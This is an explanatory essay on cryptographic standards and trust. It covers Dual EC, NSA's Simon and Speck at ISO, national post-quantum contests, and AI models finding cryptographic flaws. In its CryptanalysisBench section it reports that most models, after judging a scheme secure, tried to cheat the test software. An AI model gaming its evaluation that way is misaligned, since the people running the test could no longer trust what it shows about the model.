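Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. This would explain why the NSA asked NIST to keep Dual EC. But George's explanation fits badly with the reported payment to RSA, and it does not explain why the agency discouraged Johnson from discussing a safer *Q*.

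The Defense Department was already using Dual EC, but that is little evidence that it had no backdoor. The NSA's own use of AES and the NIST curves was good evidence for their security, because anyone might discover a mathematical weakness. A backdoor in Dual EC would instead depend on the secret number *d*, so the NSA could use the generator fairly safely as long as nobody else obtained *d*.

Bernstein doubted that the NSA could keep such a secret. On the P-256 curve, the secret is a single 78-digit number, and about half a million contractors held Top Secret clearance in 2013.

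### Seven experts review NIST

In 2014 NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisory committee to investigate. The committee recruited seven experts, whose reports NIST published in full that July:

- Vint Cerf of Google
- Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton
- Steve Lipner of Microsoft
- Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer
- Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer
- Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT
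- Fran Schrotter, chief operating officer of ANSI, which accredits the X9 committee

The experts held two conference calls and a one-day meeting with NIST's staff. Nobody from the NSA attended. Each expert wrote a separate report because federal law did not let them issue a joint one. Five of them dated their reports 6 June or earlier, having worked about as quickly as the SKIPJACK panel had in 1993. NIST did not release a large batch of emails and committee notes to the experts until 10 June.

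Felten concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment" and had "deferred extensively to NSA". He thought it highly likely that Dual EC contained an NSA backdoor, but believed NIST had assumed in good faith that it did not. He thought either the bias or the possible backdoor should have been reason enough to remove Dual EC.

A NIST employee told the experts that the agency had asked itself whether Dual EC had a backdoor, when it should instead have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have answered the second question from the mathematics alone, whereas the first required it to judge the NSA's honesty. Felten points out that Dual EC would have been a mistake even if the NSA had been entirely honest, because the mere possibility of a backdoor put people off the standard.

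Preneel, who had not seen the original documents, was harsher. He called NIST negligent and said he had too little information to decide whether it had also been complicit. Cerf thought NIST's staff had probably been too hard on themselves. They can both be right, since the staff's candour in 2014 does not excuse NIST's carelessness in 2006.

### The cheap remedies

NIST could have removed the danger in several ways, none of which needed a breakthrough or much money:

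- **Drop Dual EC.** The standard had three other generators.
- **Choose new points in public.** NIST already had a procedure for generating points from a seed by a one-way calculation. Felten suggested using it in a public ceremony, so that everyone could see that nobody knew *d*.
- **Drop more bits.** This would have fixed the bias as well.
- **Scramble the output.** A final one-way step, such as a hash function, would have stopped an attacker from recovering *sQ*.

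The last two would also have protected users from a software company that chose its own points dishonestly, whereas new points alone would have done so only if someone checked which points each product used. Felten therefore recommended that NIST design standards to make backdoors technically impossible where possible, and otherwise warn users.

The NSA's main argument for keeping its points was that people had already built devices with them. Preneel considered this very weak. Two machines that encrypt messages to each other need the same cipher but can use different random number generators. NIST could have recommended new points while still allowing the old ones in existing devices.

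### Why NIST gave way

Kelsey, in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gives four causes:

1. **Reliance on the NSA.** NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and used the NSA's.
2. **An insular committee.** The editors ignored or played down criticism from outside.
3. **Group dynamics.** Dual EC had a champion on the committee, who wanted existing products to comply with the standard.
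4. **Poor records.** Authors managed documents in their own ways, and NIST later struggled to find old drafts, notes and reasons for decisions.

Felten adds that the banking committee worked by compromise. Members of such a committee often accept a proposal if one colleague is determined to pass it and it looks harmless to everyone else. NIST was supposed to make its own decision, but it copied much of the committee's text without enough further review.

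The formal agreement between NIST and the NSA may have made matters worse. In 1989 they set up a working group, half chosen by each agency, to review NIST's security techniques before publication. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could go on to the President. NIST could not act in the meantime. Felten says that if anyone read this as giving the NSA a veto, it was inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the law. The agencies removed the dispute procedure in 2010 but kept the review. The experts' reports contain no evidence that the NSA used the procedure over Dual EC, and it may not have needed to, since NIST agreed anyway.

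### More staff, better records and distance from the NSA

All seven experts wanted a more open process, and several wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers. Rivest proposed at least two for each standard, or about 40 to start with, when NIST had a handful. Lipner suggested tracking every criticism until someone resolved it, as software companies do with bugs. Richey recommended paid independent reviews for complex proposals and for those whose origins people might question.

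They differed on how much contact NIST should have with the NSA. Lipner thought NIST should not hesitate to ask for the NSA's advice, which had improved DES. Preneel thought NIST's legal duty to coordinate with the NSA should ideally end. Rivest wanted all communications between the two agencies about standards to be in writing and on the public record. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA which other standards it knew to be weak. If the NSA refused to answer, he wanted NIST to replace any standard the NSA had heavily influenced, unless that standard had an accepted proof of security.

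The advisory committee took a middle position, saying that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". This depends on hiring people who can follow the NSA's technical arguments, because without them NIST would have little choice but to trust the NSA.

NIST set out its new procedures in a document called NISTIR 7977. The first draft, from February 2014, consisted mostly of principles such as openness and integrity. Richey complained that it gave no sign that anything had gone wrong, and Bernstein complained that it contained no protection against sabotage. A second draft in early 2015 was more specific, and NIST published the final version in March 2016.

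In a talk about the review, Kelsey described the main changes that NIST was making:

| Earlier practice | New practice |
|---|---|
| NIST sometimes listed NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements | It names them as authors and identifies the NSA's contributions |
| The NSA could contribute algorithms that outsiders had barely studied | They need public review and analysis first |
| Authors handled comments as they preferred | NIST publishes formal comments and answers each one in public |
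| Critics had no clear address for comments after the deadline | An address stays open permanently |
| Authors kept their own records | NIST plans to keep drafts, notes and analyses centrally |

Kelsey thought these changes might help but were mostly not enough to stop another Dual EC. He put more faith in a different culture at NIST, more in-house expertise and an awareness that well-funded attackers target standards bodies. He is probably right that a determined agency could get around the rules, for example by working through a private company. But the rule on comments addresses what happened with Dual EC. Gjøsteen, Brown, Ferguson and others found the flaws with ordinary public methods, and NIST never had to explain in public why it kept the generator despite the flaws.

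In 2021 NIST also began a programme to re-examine its older cryptographic publications, described in NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*.

Outsiders can publish the flaws in an AI benchmark, just as cryptographers published the flaws in Dual EC. Who would have to respond, and could anyone stop companies and governments from relying on the benchmark's scores in the meantime?

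## Simon and Speck: foreign experts refuse two NSA ciphers

In June 2013, three months before newspapers reported on Dual EC, the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck. Outside cryptographers found no attack on the full version of either. But when the United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other friendly countries objected, and in April 2018 ISO dropped the proposal.

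### Two ciphers for small devices

A cheap sensor or electronic tag may lack the power and circuitry to run AES comfortably. In 2011 NSA researchers began designing two lighter ciphers, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. Each came in ten versions, with blocks of 32 to 128 bits.

Both designs are very simple. Simon splits the block in half, as DES does, but has no S-boxes. In each round it makes three copies of one half and rotates the bits of each copy by a different number of places. It combines two copies with AND, which gives a 1 only where both bits are 1. It then XORs the result with the third copy, the other half and part of the key. Speck uses ordinary addition instead of AND. One round of either cipher scrambles very little, so their security depends heavily on the number of rounds.

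NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* counts more than 70 outside analyses. According to the designers, the best attacks published by 2017 left at least 25% of the rounds unbroken in every version, and about 30% on average. AES with a 128-bit key has a similar margin of 3 rounds out of 10.

According to *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017), the NSA wanted companies that sell to the US government to use the ciphers, and thought ISO approval would make this more likely. The United States proposed the ciphers in the autumn of 2014. In the first round of comments, Russia supported the proposal, while Germany and Norway objected.

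### A missing explanation

Designers of a new cipher normally publish a design rationale, which lists the attacks they tried and explains choices such as the number of rounds. The NSA published no such rationale for the security of Simon and Speck. When ISO's experts asked for one in 2015, Louis Wingers, one of the designers, told a meeting in Jaipur, India, that providing it was not the designers' job.

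Two of the designers, Wingers and Doug Shors, were also the project's editors, so they decided how to respond to comments. In 2016 many experts wrote that they did not trust the ciphers' security. The editors replied that ISO had already decided to start the project.

Dual EC made all this look worse, because ISO had also adopted it. An NSA delegate in Jaipur reportedly called it the elephant in the room, and said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. Afterwards Christian Wenzel-Benner, a German delegate, asked dozens of cryptographers for support. He asked how companies could be expected to trust algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard a few years earlier. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Menn, "I don't trust the designers."

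Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them. Even he said that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent".

### Reconstructing the security margin

The NSA finally produced a rationale in the spring of 2017. It mostly cited other people's research and did not say how the designers had chosen the number of rounds. ISO's experts tried to work out the security margins from the figures it did contain. For the version of Simon with a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key, which has 68 rounds, the calculation goes roughly like this:

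1. The best single path for a differential attack becomes too unlikely to be useful at about 37 rounds.
2. Many paths can start and end with the same differences, which makes the pattern easier to detect. The NSA's "very conservative" estimate was that this could add 50% to the number of rounds, making 55.5.
3. An attacker can usually get past one more round at each end, making 57.5.
4. That leaves 10.5 of the 68 rounds, a margin of about 15%.

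A similar calculation for Speck found no version with a margin above about 18%. The NSA then changed its 50% estimate to 25%, which would raise the margin in the Simon example to 29%. It said readers had mistaken a cautious upper limit for an exact value. But the designers had privately told one of the experts that a detectable pattern probably existed at 18 rounds, apparently in the smallest version of Simon. The single-path limit for that version is 12 rounds, so 18 is exactly 50% more.

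The experts had estimated how far future attacks might get, and a cipher with a 15% margin is still unbroken. They objected to having to guess at a calculation the designers had presumably done years before. When they asked the editors to explain it, the editors said that any native English speaker would have understood the document.

### Concessions and votes

The NSA was more flexible about block sizes. When a cipher with *n*-bit blocks encrypts about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> blocks under the same key, two of the encrypted blocks are likely to match, and a match can reveal something about the messages. A match becomes likely after about 100 megabytes of data with 48-bit blocks, 34 gigabytes with 64-bit blocks, and 300 billion gigabytes with 128-bit blocks.

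The editors removed the 48-bit versions in October 2016 and everything below 128 bits the following spring. This dealt with the objection, but it also removed the versions best suited to very small devices. The NSA had based its efficiency claims for the ciphers mainly on those versions.

National standards bodies voted three times on whether to advance the proposal. It needed about two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions.

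| Ballot closed | Block sizes | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Some below 128 bits | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | 128 bits only | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 128 bits only | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot narrowly passed, but ISO also requires consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues. At a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, the experts asked the editors whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer either question, and the meeting decided to hold a third ballot.

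After that ballot failed, delegates met in Wuhan, China, in April 2018. Eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group explained that the designers had refused to disclose more about their methods and that it did not understand the ciphers' security well enough. It added that its decision was "not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms".

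Techdirt's *International Standards Body Rejects Weakened IOT Encryption Methods Pushed By The NSA* (2018) repeats complaints that NSA delegates had been "outrageously adversarial" towards critics. The meetings were closed and the most detailed accounts come from opponents, so the delegates' conduct is less certain than the votes.

### Probably sound, and still refused

The ciphers probably had no backdoor. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (Schneier, 2018), Bruce Schneier doubted that they had one, and Techdirt found no evidence that researchers had discovered one. The designs have no equivalent of Dual EC's two points, whose hidden relationship only the NSA could know, so a deliberate weakness would have to be a mathematical one that outsiders might also find. The NSA also certified the versions with 128-bit blocks and 256-bit keys for national security systems, which counts in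 their favour, as it does for AES.

After the rejection, NSA stated that it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit either cipher. This nearly answers the second Berlin question, but it came too late to affect the vote. The same paper notes that a majority of voting countries supported the proposal every time. It gives the effective threshold as 75%, which would mean that even the second ballot fell short.

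ISO had little to lose by refusing. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Menn that there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ciphers, since similar ones already existed. A small chance of a hidden weakness is a good enough reason to reject a product that adds little. The choice would have been harder if Simon and Speck had been the only ciphers that small devices could run.

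The NSA's reputation was part of the problem, but ISO does not reject every government-backed cipher. ICCS's *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) lists five Chinese national algorithms or algorithm families that ISO adopted between 2018 and 2021, including the cipher SM4. If the NSA had published a full rationale in 2013 and let someone else edit the draft, it might have won over a few more countries, though Dunkelman would probably still have voted no.

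Simon and Speck did get into other ISO standards. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote, ISO published two standards for using the ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, which companies and armies use to track goods.

### China's separate contest

Countries that distrust a foreign standard can also write their own. China already has a full set of national algorithms, and it is now choosing replacements that can resist quantum computers. Its cryptologic research association held a contest in 2018 that drew 36 entries. QApp's *CACR post-quantum competition* reports that the contest admitted only Chinese developers.

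The current contest is open to entrants worldwide. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS), which develops China's standards for protecting information that is not a state secret, announced it on 5 February 2025. ICCS published draft requirements for comment, then issued the final ones on 9 October. Entrants could submit public-key schemes and hash functions until the end of April 2026 and revise them until the end of June. ICCS also plans to call for block ciphers like AES. It has appointed groups of experts to assess security, performance and other features, and has promised a status report after each round.

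The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* cites experts who think that China fears US backdoors and wants to be technologically self-reliant. Some Chinese cryptographers also object to NIST's chosen schemes on technical grounds, because they distrust the extra algebraic structure and would rather do without it. Chinese researchers have still taken part in NIST's post-quantum contest. Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* mentions a team, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose entry reached the second round.

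Foreign cryptographers wanted to know how open the Chinese contest would be. After Guilin Wang (2025) shared news of the launch on NIST's mailing list, John Preuß Mattsson asked there whether ICCS would publish the comments it received, as NIST does. He also warned that the ICCS draft repeated the strict preimage requirement from NIST's SHA-3 contest, which he said people now regard as a mistake.

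By March 2026 ICCS was promising mailing lists for public review. In the Chinese text of its slides, it also reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, but the English translation beside it omits this. There may be good reasons to modify a winner, as there were with SHA-3, but foreign entrants would probably want to know about the rule beforehand.

ICCS published 119 proposals in September 2026, and outsiders started breaking them almost immediately. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counts 104 public findings in three days and reports that researchers broke five designs on the second day. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China had compiled 556 findings after two months. Some are programming bugs that the designers can fix. As of early December, ICCS had not chosen any winners.

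China is also tightening the rules on how its industries use cryptography. ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a draft issued on 20 November that sets requirements for networks in energy, transport, finance and other vital sectors.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched a post-quantum cryptography contest in November 2021. It started a year later with 16 candidates, which the organizers cut to eight in December 2023, and they announced four winners in January 2025. Two of the winners, HAETAE and AIMer, are signature schemes, while SMAUG-T and NTRU+ let two devices agree on a secret key. Foreign cryptographers examined the last eight candidates, for example in *Report on evaluation of KpqC Round-2 candidates* (Bernstein, Cottaar and colleagues, 2024).

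South Korea's National Intelligence Service helped set up the group that ran the contest. Venture Square's *크립토랩, 한국형 양자내성암호 공모전서 최종 알고리즘 선정* reports that the company behind SMAUG-T developed its entry with the military's Defense Counterintelligence Command. A foreign buyer who distrusts NIST because of the NSA could make the same complaint about South Korea. The NSA, by contrast, did not enter the AES contest.

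*Memory-Efficient Implementation of SMAUG-T and HAETAE* (Hyoung, Cho and colleagues, 2026) still described those two winners as targets for national standardisation. The government is already testing all four winners. Digital Today reports that pilot projects in energy, healthcare and public administration used them along with three US standards. South Korea aims to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2035.

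### What separate standards cost and protect

Two devices can communicate securely only if they support the same scheme. A company that sells in the United States, China and South Korea may have to build, test and maintain three sets of cryptography, which adds code where mistakes can occur. Holding separate contests also leaves fewer reviewers for each one. China's 119 proposals arrived while cryptographers were still examining the remaining signature schemes in NIST's contest.

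The main benefit of mathematical diversity is that one mathematical discovery is less likely to break everything at once. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) says security researchers often see diversity as a hedge for this reason.

Suppose two countries each adopt a different encryption scheme, and each scheme has an independent 5% chance of failing within twenty years. The chance that both fail is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%. Each country still faces a 5% risk, although it could switch to the other scheme if its own failed. If people encrypt their data with both schemes from the start, so that an attacker has to break both, their risk falls to 0.25%. They also don't have to decide which government to trust, as long as they believe at least one scheme is sound.

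This only works if the schemes fail independently, and national standards can be less independent than they look. PQShield's *South Korea announces winners of KpqC competition* describes HAETAE as a close variant of one US standard and says SMAUG-T relies on the same mathematical problem as another. A breakthrough on that problem could break the Korean and US schemes together. China's contest might add more protection if it picks schemes built on different mathematics.

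Separate standards are therefore a definite burden, and they improve security only some of the time. Governments that distrust each other's AI testers could likewise write their own tests. Would several national tests catch more dangerous models than one shared test, or would they all miss the same ones?

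## The post-quantum contest and attacks found by AI

The US standards that China and South Korea are now matching came from a NIST contest that began in 2016. A large enough quantum computer could quickly break elliptic curves and RSA, the oldest widely used public-key scheme, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody has built such a machine, but an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them if one is ever built. Steven Bellovin recalls in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA told its suppliers in 2015 to prepare for quantum-resistant schemes, although nobody had standardised any yet.

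### From 82 entries to three standards

NIST ran the contest much as it had run AES, but it took longer because the mathematics was newer.

| Date | Stage | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Deadline for entries | 82 received, 69 accepted |
| January 2019 | Second round begins | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round begins | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First winners | 4 chosen, 4 others kept for a fourth round |
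| August 2024 | First standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | Fourth round ends | 1 more chosen |

Two of the three standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. An ML-KEM public key is essentially a long list of equations about a secret, each slightly wrong. School algebra would be enough to solve the equations if they were exact, but the errors make every known method take impossibly long. ML-KEM builds its equations from a repeating pattern to keep the keys short, and cryptographers call lattices with this kind of pattern structured. The third standard, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, but its signatures are large.

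NIST wanted to depend less on structured lattices, so in 2022 it asked for more signature schemes. It received 50 by June 2023, accepted 40, cut them to 14 in October 2024 and sent nine to a third round in 2026.

### Two late breaks

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the contest's three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research published an attack that could recover a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. The attack worked on the smallest version the designers submitted for the second round.

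A public key in that version consists of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns. To sign a document, the signer must find values that make the equations produce the document's fingerprint. Finding such values is extremely hard for random equations, but Rainbow's have a hidden two-layer structure, and a signer who knows it can fix some of the unknowns and easily solve for the rest.

Designers had added the second layer to make the keys smaller, but Beullens found that it also gave attackers a shortcut. The attacker picks a direction at random. About one time in 16, it yields 64 linear equations that part of the secret key must satisfy. These equations eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, and a laptop can find the other 32 in a few hours. If the laptop finds no solution, the attacker picks another direction. Once the attacker has one piece of the key, the rest can be recovered quickly.

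SIKE lasted slightly longer. NIST moved it to the fourth round in early July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

A SIKE secret key is a path through a huge network of elliptic curves. Each step follows an isogeny, the kind of map between curves that Bernstein and Lange used in their argument about the NIST curves. In the smallest version, one user's path has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are roughly 2<sup>217</sup> possible paths. So that two users can arrive at the same key, each also publishes where their secret path sends two known points.

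Castryck and Decru used those extra points to check the path a piece at a time. The attacker guesses the first few steps, then uses the points to glue two curves together into a more complicated surface. If the guess is right, a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani implies that a certain map will split the surface back into two curves, which almost never happens after a wrong guess. The attacker therefore needs at most a few hundred checks, much as a combination lock would be quick to open if each wheel clicked at the right digit.

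When they were broken, the basic scheme behind SIKE had been public for eleven years and Rainbow for seventeen. Many specialists had studied both, and neither attack needed special equipment. The attack on SIKE used Kani's theorem, which was published before the scheme was proposed but belonged to a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. Long survival under public review is weaker evidence of security when the reviewers all have similar training.

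Still, both breaks came before NIST had standardised either scheme. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but they had used it on top of ordinary encryption, so the break alone did not expose anyone's data. Breaks this late are also unusual. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, went through 183 candidates from four NIST contests and listed 47 that an attacker could break fairly quickly in practice. All of those except SIKE had left their contests by the end of the second round. (Rainbow is not among the 47, because its attack was too slow for the list.)

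### Bernstein sues for the records

Although the attacks were public, Daniel J. Bernstein complained that NIST kept its deliberations private. He announced in *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (cr.yp.to blog, 2022) that he was suing NIST for its records. He had asked in June 2021 for all its communications with the NSA about the contest, and fourteen months later he had received none. The NSA first took part publicly in July 2020, and NIST acknowledged in slides that September that the NSA had given it feedback before then.

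Bernstein had entries in the contest, so he was not a neutral critic, but he had good reasons to ask. In 1991 NIST had presented a signature standard as its own proposal, and only a lawsuit revealed that the NSA had designed it. After Dual EC, the outside reviewers had asked NIST to document its decisions and say whom it had consulted.

His suspicion could be right even if the NSA corrupted none of the designers. The agency might already know how to break one family of schemes, perhaps because it hired the best specialists years ago, and could then nudge NIST towards that family. Honest foreign designers made AES easier to trust, but they would not protect against this.

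NIST answered in its slides that "NIST alone makes the PQC standardization decisions, based on publicly available information". In 2021 it added that it had "shown all our work". Bernstein found the second claim absurd because most of what NIST had put online was copies of the entries. He was right that outsiders could not check either claim without the records.

The best evidence against sabotage is that the NSA requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA for the government's own national security systems. Bernstein doubts that the risk of foreign spies finding a weakness would deter the agency, and he points to the short key in DES. But DES was for unclassified data, so its short key did not put the NSA's own secrets at risk.

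He also thought it suspicious that the NSA did not expect to approve hybrids, which encrypt data with an old scheme and a new one together, because an agency that could secretly break the new scheme would want people to drop the old one. In December 2026, however, the NSA accepted a widely used hybrid. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes this as a sign that the agency had objected to hybrids only for the sake of simplicity.

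Bernstein and NIST also disagree about the strength of Kyber-512, the smallest version of the scheme that became ML-KEM. NIST wanted it to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes about 2<sup>143</sup> elementary operations to break. The best attacks on Kyber-512 use so much memory that moving the data may take more work than the calculations. In 2023 Bernstein accused NIST of multiplying these two amounts of work when it should have added them.

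Suppose an attack takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and each step takes 2<sup>20</sup> operations for calculation and the equivalent of 2<sup>30</sup> for memory. Adding the two per-step figures gives a total of about 2<sup>130</sup>, while multiplying them gives 2<sup>150</sup>. Only the second total would meet NIST's requirement.

Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, told *New Scientist* that he disagreed with Bernstein's analysis, that the question had no certain scientific answer and that Kyber-512 met the requirement. Nobody is close to breaking even Kyber-512. NIST recommends the next larger version by default, so most users do not need to know who is right.

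### HAWK falls to a model and one researcher

HAWK was one of the nine schemes in the third round of the signature contest. Its public key describes a simple lattice in disguise, and the secret key undoes the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would give an attacker a shortcut, but nobody knew whether anyone could find such a symmetry.

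Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack found by Claude Mythos Preview. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing at list prices.

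The model then wrote a program that ran the full attack, and Anthropic published a paper with demonstration code. Ordinary computers can now break the smallest version, so anyone who doubts the result can run the attack themselves.

Attacks that nobody can run are much harder to check. The same model improved an attack on 7-round AES that requires the encrypted versions of 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, more than anyone could collect. The model took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct.

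Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, consulted academics, and gave advance copies of its results to the US government and some companies. On 28 July it published the results and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, but their effective key strength had roughly halved. Restoring it would have required keys twice as large, and small keys had been one of HAWK's main attractions.

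### A benchmark made of old contest entries

The work on HAWK was a single success, and Anthropic chose which successes to publish. CryptanalysisBench is broader. Researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions assembled its 191 tasks, most of them based on entries in the AES, SHA-3, post-quantum and lightweight cryptography contests. The researchers include Orr Dunkelman, who had opposed Simon and Speck at ISO.

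In each task, a model gets a scheme's source code and tries to break the scheme, for example by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the questions the rules allow. The model has to submit a script that carries out its attack unaided, and the testers run the script again with fresh secrets. Some tasks require only a yes or a no, which a model could guess, so the script has to win at least 17 games out of 20. That happens by luck about once in 780 attempts.

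The first group of tasks contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The other 142 have no known attack that is fast enough to run in the test, so Fluri and colleagues also made three weakened versions of each. They tested five models and gave each two attempts at every task.

| Model | Known breaks | Easy version | Medium version | Hard version | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
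| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The last column makes the models look better at cryptanalysis than they were. Together they broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited programming bugs in the submitted code and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Only two exploited flaws in the design itself, and as far as the researchers know, both flaws were new:

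- **SpoC**, an encryption scheme, skips an initial scrambling step when the message is empty. Two models independently found that two requests were enough to reveal the whole key.
- **KINDI**, a post-quantum entry, came with a proof that it could safely leave out a common but slow check. The proof was wrong, and Mythos 5 used the error to recover the secret key.

Reviewers could have found the SpoC flaw by hand, but it had apparently gone unnoticed since the contest. Few people try to break losing entries, so cheap automated review could help most with those.

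The models may also have remembered some of the known attacks from their training data. To test for this, the researchers included AIMer, one of South Korea's four winning schemes. A paper from May 2026, too recent for the models' training data, had shown how to recover AIMer's secret key if someone misuses the scheme by combining the same secret with many public starting values. The paper's simpler method needs about 109 of these. Two models succeeded with only 25, using a trick of their own, but none rediscovered the paper's more powerful method.

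No model reproduced the attack on SIKE. The models often named the right attack on a scheme but ran out of time before making it work. When they judged a full-strength scheme secure, most of them spent their remaining time looking for ways to cheat the test software.

Three of the eight researchers work for Anthropic, and an Anthropic model came first. That matters less here than in most AI benchmarks, because a script either recovers the key or fails. The selection of models is a bigger limitation. The researchers could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the companies' safeguards blocked the work, and they could use Mythos 5 only through their colleagues at Anthropic.

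### A warning without a named algorithm

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a set of results about lattices, including a new quantum attack on structured lattices. Two weeks earlier it had shown the results to several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which has 21 members from universities and companies. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calculated that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against even the smallest versions of NIST's standards. The attack threatened nobody, but it mattered in theory because it showed that structured lattices gain strength more slowly than people had thought as one measure of their size grows.

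Two days later the US government issued a separate warning that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. It did not name the companies, the algorithms or the method. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that the discoveries, together with quantum computers, were a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day the NSA and two other US agencies wrote in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

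According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They can both be true. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while few people care whether someone can read their shopping history by then. Valsorda suggests that the attack may already work but cost too much for all but a few organisations.

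British officials were calmer. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious but called it neither imminent nor pervasive.

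In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not make clear whether both companies had found the same weaknesses.

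### What outsiders worked out

Cryptographers had to look for hints in the NSA's wording. The agency told operators to check for several kinds of algorithms. Its list included all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521, but it didn't include RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These include P-256, which uses one of the NSA's once-mysterious seeds, and Bernstein's Curve25519.

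Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure what to conclude from the same list. The NSA had already recommended P-384 and long RSA keys in earlier guidance, so he would have expected the same list with or without a new attack. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing but could not share the details. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him advising people to assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

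Valsorda is probably right that the weakness is in elliptic curves. The government's remedy is to replace public-key schemes, so the weakness is presumably in one of those, and the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA. If he is right, people spent 26 years asking whether the NSA had picked a bad curve and missed a weakness that may affect every curve of that size.

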